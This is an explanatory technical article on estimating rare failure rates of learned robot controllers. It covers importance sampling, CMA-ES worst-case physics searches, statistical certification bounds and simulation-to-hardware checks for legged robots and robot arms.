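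In a test of 1,000 episodes, the robot meets the rare physics about 91 times instead of once. Its falls there add 91 × 0.011, or about 1, to the sum, and so 0.001 to the estimate. About one test in eleven also includes a fall under other physics, which adds another 0.0011. Over many such tests, the estimates average 0.0011, the correct value. A random test of the same length would record no falls about a third of the time.

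A bad predictor can make a single test misleading. If it assigned the rare physics the lowest failure probability of all, one in a million, the test would include that physics only once in 10,000 episodes. About 90 percent of 1,000-episode tests would miss it and usually give a failure rate of zero. Most of the others would give about nine times the true rate. The estimate would still be unbiased, but only because these errors cancel out over many repeated tests.

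On the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimate against 20 million random episodes. They also suggest running the random and guided tests side by side, which protects against a poor predictor and at worst doubles the number of episodes needed for random testing alone.

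### Whether weak and strong policies fail alike

These experiments varied the starting posture and kept the physics fixed, so they don't show how often a humanoid encounters physics that makes it fall. The method also applies to simulator parameters, which Uesato and colleagues list among the conditions a tester can control. If the predictor took ξ as input instead of the posture, it would estimate the failure rate under each physics, which would show whether a policy's falls are concentrated in one regime.

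The method assumes that earlier, weaker policies fail under much the same conditions as the finished policy. Only the predictor's ranking of conditions affects the search, so the overall failure rate it predicts can be wrong. If a weak policy fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one under every condition, the ranking is the same for both.

That assumption seems reasonable for learning failures, because a policy that never learned to handle slippery ground probably fell there early in training too. It is less safe for trade-off failures. A half-trained robot might cross slippery ground slowly and stay up, then learn a fast gait that makes it fall there. A predictor trained mostly on the slow versions would rate slippery ground as safe. Nobody has tested this with varied physics in the humanoid experiment, but the method would be most likely to miss failures of this kind.

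The predictor's training data would also contain few rare combinations of parameters, no matter how often the weaker policies fell under them. Engineers would therefore have to run some early versions under deliberately extreme physics as well.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train their risk predictor on the current policy rather than older ones and update it after each round of improvement. They ran tests with a simulated four-legged Go2 robot on varied terrain and with robot arms under external forces. The predictor needs examples of the current policy's failures, which become rarer as the policy improves. Its score ranks situations by risk but is not a calibrated probability.

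Their sampler also draws some situations uniformly at random, so that every situation has some chance of selection. If a fraction ε of draws are uniform and the original distribution is uniform too, no single weight can exceed 1/ε. However, they choose new perturbations throughout an episode, and the weights multiply. Twenty choices with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of about a million, so one unlucky episode can dominate the estimate. Physical constants that stay fixed for an episode need only one weight, so importance sampling suits them better.

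Older methods of rare-event estimation approach failures in stages. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes one that moves its samples through increasingly rare regions until they reach the failures. The method needs a continuous score for how close each episode came to failing. Uesato and colleagues considered such methods unsuitable because they had only a yes-or-no record of falls. For a walking robot, the score could be the lowest height of its torso, but this would help only if the torso dipped in conditions not yet bad enough to cause a fall.

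### Searching for the worst physics

The simplest way to search for the worst physics is to test every setting on a grid, as in the sweeps of walking robots. With ten values per parameter, a grid over six parameters has a million settings, and one over the 17 parameters in Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing task would have 10^17.

An evolutionary optimizer called CMA-ES tests far fewer settings. It draws a small batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and runs the policy under each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the settings with the lowest returns and repeats. The distribution's shape reflects how parameters work together, so the search can move toward heavy torsos and slippery floors at once. Describing that shape takes 153 numbers for 17 parameters and 4,560 for 95, so larger problems need more episodes, but the number of episodes doesn't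 grow tenfold with each added parameter.

Like the sampler in RoML, however, the optimizer can miss a tiny pocket of failures if returns don't decline on the way to it.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses such searches to train controllers. Its method, IWOCS, trains an ordinary policy for one setting of the physics, finds the setting where that policy does worst, trains another policy for that setting, and repeats. The final controller keeps all the policies and uses whichever has the lowest predicted return from the current state. It ignores any policy whose physics model mispredicted the last step, and if none remain, it uses a policy trained with domain randomization.

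On 11 tasks with two or three parameters, the controllers' worst-case returns averaged 1.88 with CMA-ES and 2.04 with a grid, on a scale where Tanabe and colleagues' worst-case training scores 1. CMA-ES therefore did almost as well as the grid, even where a grid was practical.

The IWOCS hopper results help explain why both of Tanabe and colleagues' hoppers fell under their worst physics when friction and torso mass varied. The grid version of IWOCS scored 6.52 on the rescaled measure, which converts to a worst-case return of more than 3,000. A controller can therefore keep the hopper up across that whole grid, so the falls were avoidable. IWOCS also had a higher average, which points to a learning failure, although its controller checks the previous step and so has slightly more information than the hoppers it beat.

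The worst physics depends on the policy, so engineers have to repeat the search after retraining. In a task where a humanoid had to stand up, all ten runs found the same worst physics for the first policy. After one round of retraining, the worst physics had changed in six runs. In four of those six, it had moved to the opposite end of one parameter's range.

A search for the lowest return also tends to select physics under which no policy could succeed. For the ant, Zouitine and colleagues found that the worst settings had almost no mass or friction, which made its movements chaotic. IWOCS did poorly on the ant, and they suspect that training on such settings gave the learning algorithm misleading data.

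One way to avoid this is to test only conditions that some policy has already handled. For that reason, Uesato and colleagues took their starting postures from another humanoid's successful episodes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that takes less work. The paper tests models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and uses CMA-ES to vary 25 features of the scene, such as object positions and lighting. The policy runs four times in each scene, and if it fails all four times, the scene is scored as if the policy had never failed.

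That rule suits their purpose of collecting successful episodes for further training, but it is a poor way to find catastrophic failures. If the policy fails in a scene 90 percent of the time, there is a 66 percent chance that it will fail four times in a row and the search will drop the scene. The search will always drop a scene where the policy always fails, even if a different policy would succeed there easily.

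### Certificates with a 5 percent threshold

A search that finds no failure does not bound how often failures occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that searches usually cover only part of the conditions that cause failure, and proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a finite-sample guarantee.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses plain random episodes instead, for buyers who can run a policy but not inspect it. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a limit on safety violations. Counting both matters because one simulated ant failed its task in only 1.5 percent of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8 percent.

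They run 10,000 episodes under each setting and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. If k episodes fail out of N, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (N choose j) p^j (1 − p)^{N−j} = δ

If the true failure rate equaled the bound p, a result this good or better would occur with probability δ. With no failures and δ = 0.05, this gives the 3/n rule. The policy passes if the bound is at most 5 percent. To keep the chance of any wrong bound across 12 settings below 10 percent, they use δ = 0.1/12 for each setting. A policy then passes only if it fails in no more than about 4.5 percent of the test episodes.

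In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals safely while its physical parameters changed from episode to episode. The researchers tested four policies, two of them trained with an adjustable penalty for safety violations. The table gives failure rates without sensor noise and, for the most reliable policy, the upper bound in brackets.

| Level of physics variation | PPO | PPO with penalty | TRPO | TRPO with penalty |
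|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 4.59% (5.12%) |
| 0.10 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 19.8% | 4.77% (5.30%) |
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 13.8% | 19.3% | 4.31% (4.82%) |
| 0.50 | 19.8% | 14.7% | 19.5% | 5.25% (5.81%) |

Only TRPO with the penalty at level 0.25 passed. With sensor noise, every policy failed in more than half of its episodes at every level, so noisy sensors caused far more failures than varied physics.

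The difference between 4.59 and 4.31 percent is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it, and it doesn't show that the car drives better when its physics varies. The policy's true failure rate is close enough to the threshold that another 10,000 episodes might reverse the result.

The bound applies to failures pooled over all the physics at that level. Suppose a policy always fails in a regime of probability 0.04 and never fails elsewhere. It would fail in about 400 of 10,000 episodes, the bound would be about 4.5 percent, and the policy would meet a 5 percent threshold about 99 times out of 100. A pooled certificate of 5 percent therefore can't rule out that a policy always fails in a given regime with a probability below 5 percent.

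Lowering the threshold for the pooled failure rate helps only while it stays above the rate of ordinary failures. If a policy fails in 1 percent of episodes under all conditions, no pooled test can validly certify a failure rate of 0.1 percent, so none can rule out that the policy always fails in a regime that makes up 0.1 percent of episodes. Testing that regime separately would take far fewer episodes.

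GS and colleagues come closer to this with fixed physics. They set mass and friction to 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times their defaults and ran 10,000 episodes under each of the nine combinations. All four policies failed the 5 percent threshold under every combination. But the failure rate of TRPO with the penalty stayed between 4.59 and 5.25 percent, which suggests that its failures were not concentrated at any extreme combination in this narrow range.

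### Stress tests of legged robots and arms

Recent stress tests vary more than physical constants, and several find that small changes can cause failure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Shi and co-workers searched for combinations of small changes to a four-legged robot's commands, its sensor readings and the external forces on it. These combinations made learned controllers fail where changes of only one kind did not.

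For robot arms, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping, inserting parts or opening drawers. *Eva-VLA* (2025) uses CMA-ES to find harmful object positions, lighting and visual patches. *RobustVLA* (2025) comes closest to testing dynamics. It reports that slight errors in the arm's actions, like those caused by poor motor calibration or delays, lead to large failures, and it attributes these failures partly to training demonstrations that seldom show how to recover from a mistake.

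A "stress test" may make only some conditions hard. *SOLO* (2026) runs a humanoid 100 times on each terrain at close to maximum difficulty, but with pushes and sensor noise switched off. Even 100 successes on a terrain would leave a failure rate of 3 percent possible there, and they would not show what happens when somebody also pushes the robot.

Other tests use hard conditions but average the results. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, disturbed a simulated four-legged robot from six directions. Their controller survived 77.29 percent of the time on average, compared with 50.35 percent for a controller without learning, but the average does not show whether its falls came mostly from one direction.

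### From simulated failures to real robots

Importance sampling gives the failure rate only for the distribution that the engineers chose. If 2 percent of the robots built had the rare physics in the worked example, the failure rate would be about 0.02 instead of 0.0011. The engineers can recalculate the rate from the same test episodes by changing the weights, but only if somebody has measured the real robots.

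The simulator must also reproduce the failure itself accurately. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trains 40 policies in 18 simulators that learn a robot's motion from data, and checks how well the policies walk. Two policies from the released version of the simulator still had fall rates of 35 and 31 percent. Searching for rare failures in such a simulator would reveal little about the robot until the simulator's common failures matched the robot's.

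Success rates miss some kinds of harm. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested a real ANYmal-D on a 25-centimetre step, with three trained policies per method and 100 crossings per policy. The researchers marked where the robot's shins hit the step, and they warn that policies that complete the same task can differ greatly in how they touch the terrain. A simulated search that counts only falls would score a crossing with repeated knocks the same as a clean one.

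Hardware trials can check, at modest cost, whether the failures found by a search also happen on the real robot. Engineers can recreate the predicted condition, for example by adding a payload and using a floor of known friction, and run the policy a few times with the robot in a safety harness. If the robot falls, the failure is real. If it stays up, the simulator was probably wrong about that condition, but the trial does not show that the policy is safe under conditions that the search never reached or the simulator could not represent.
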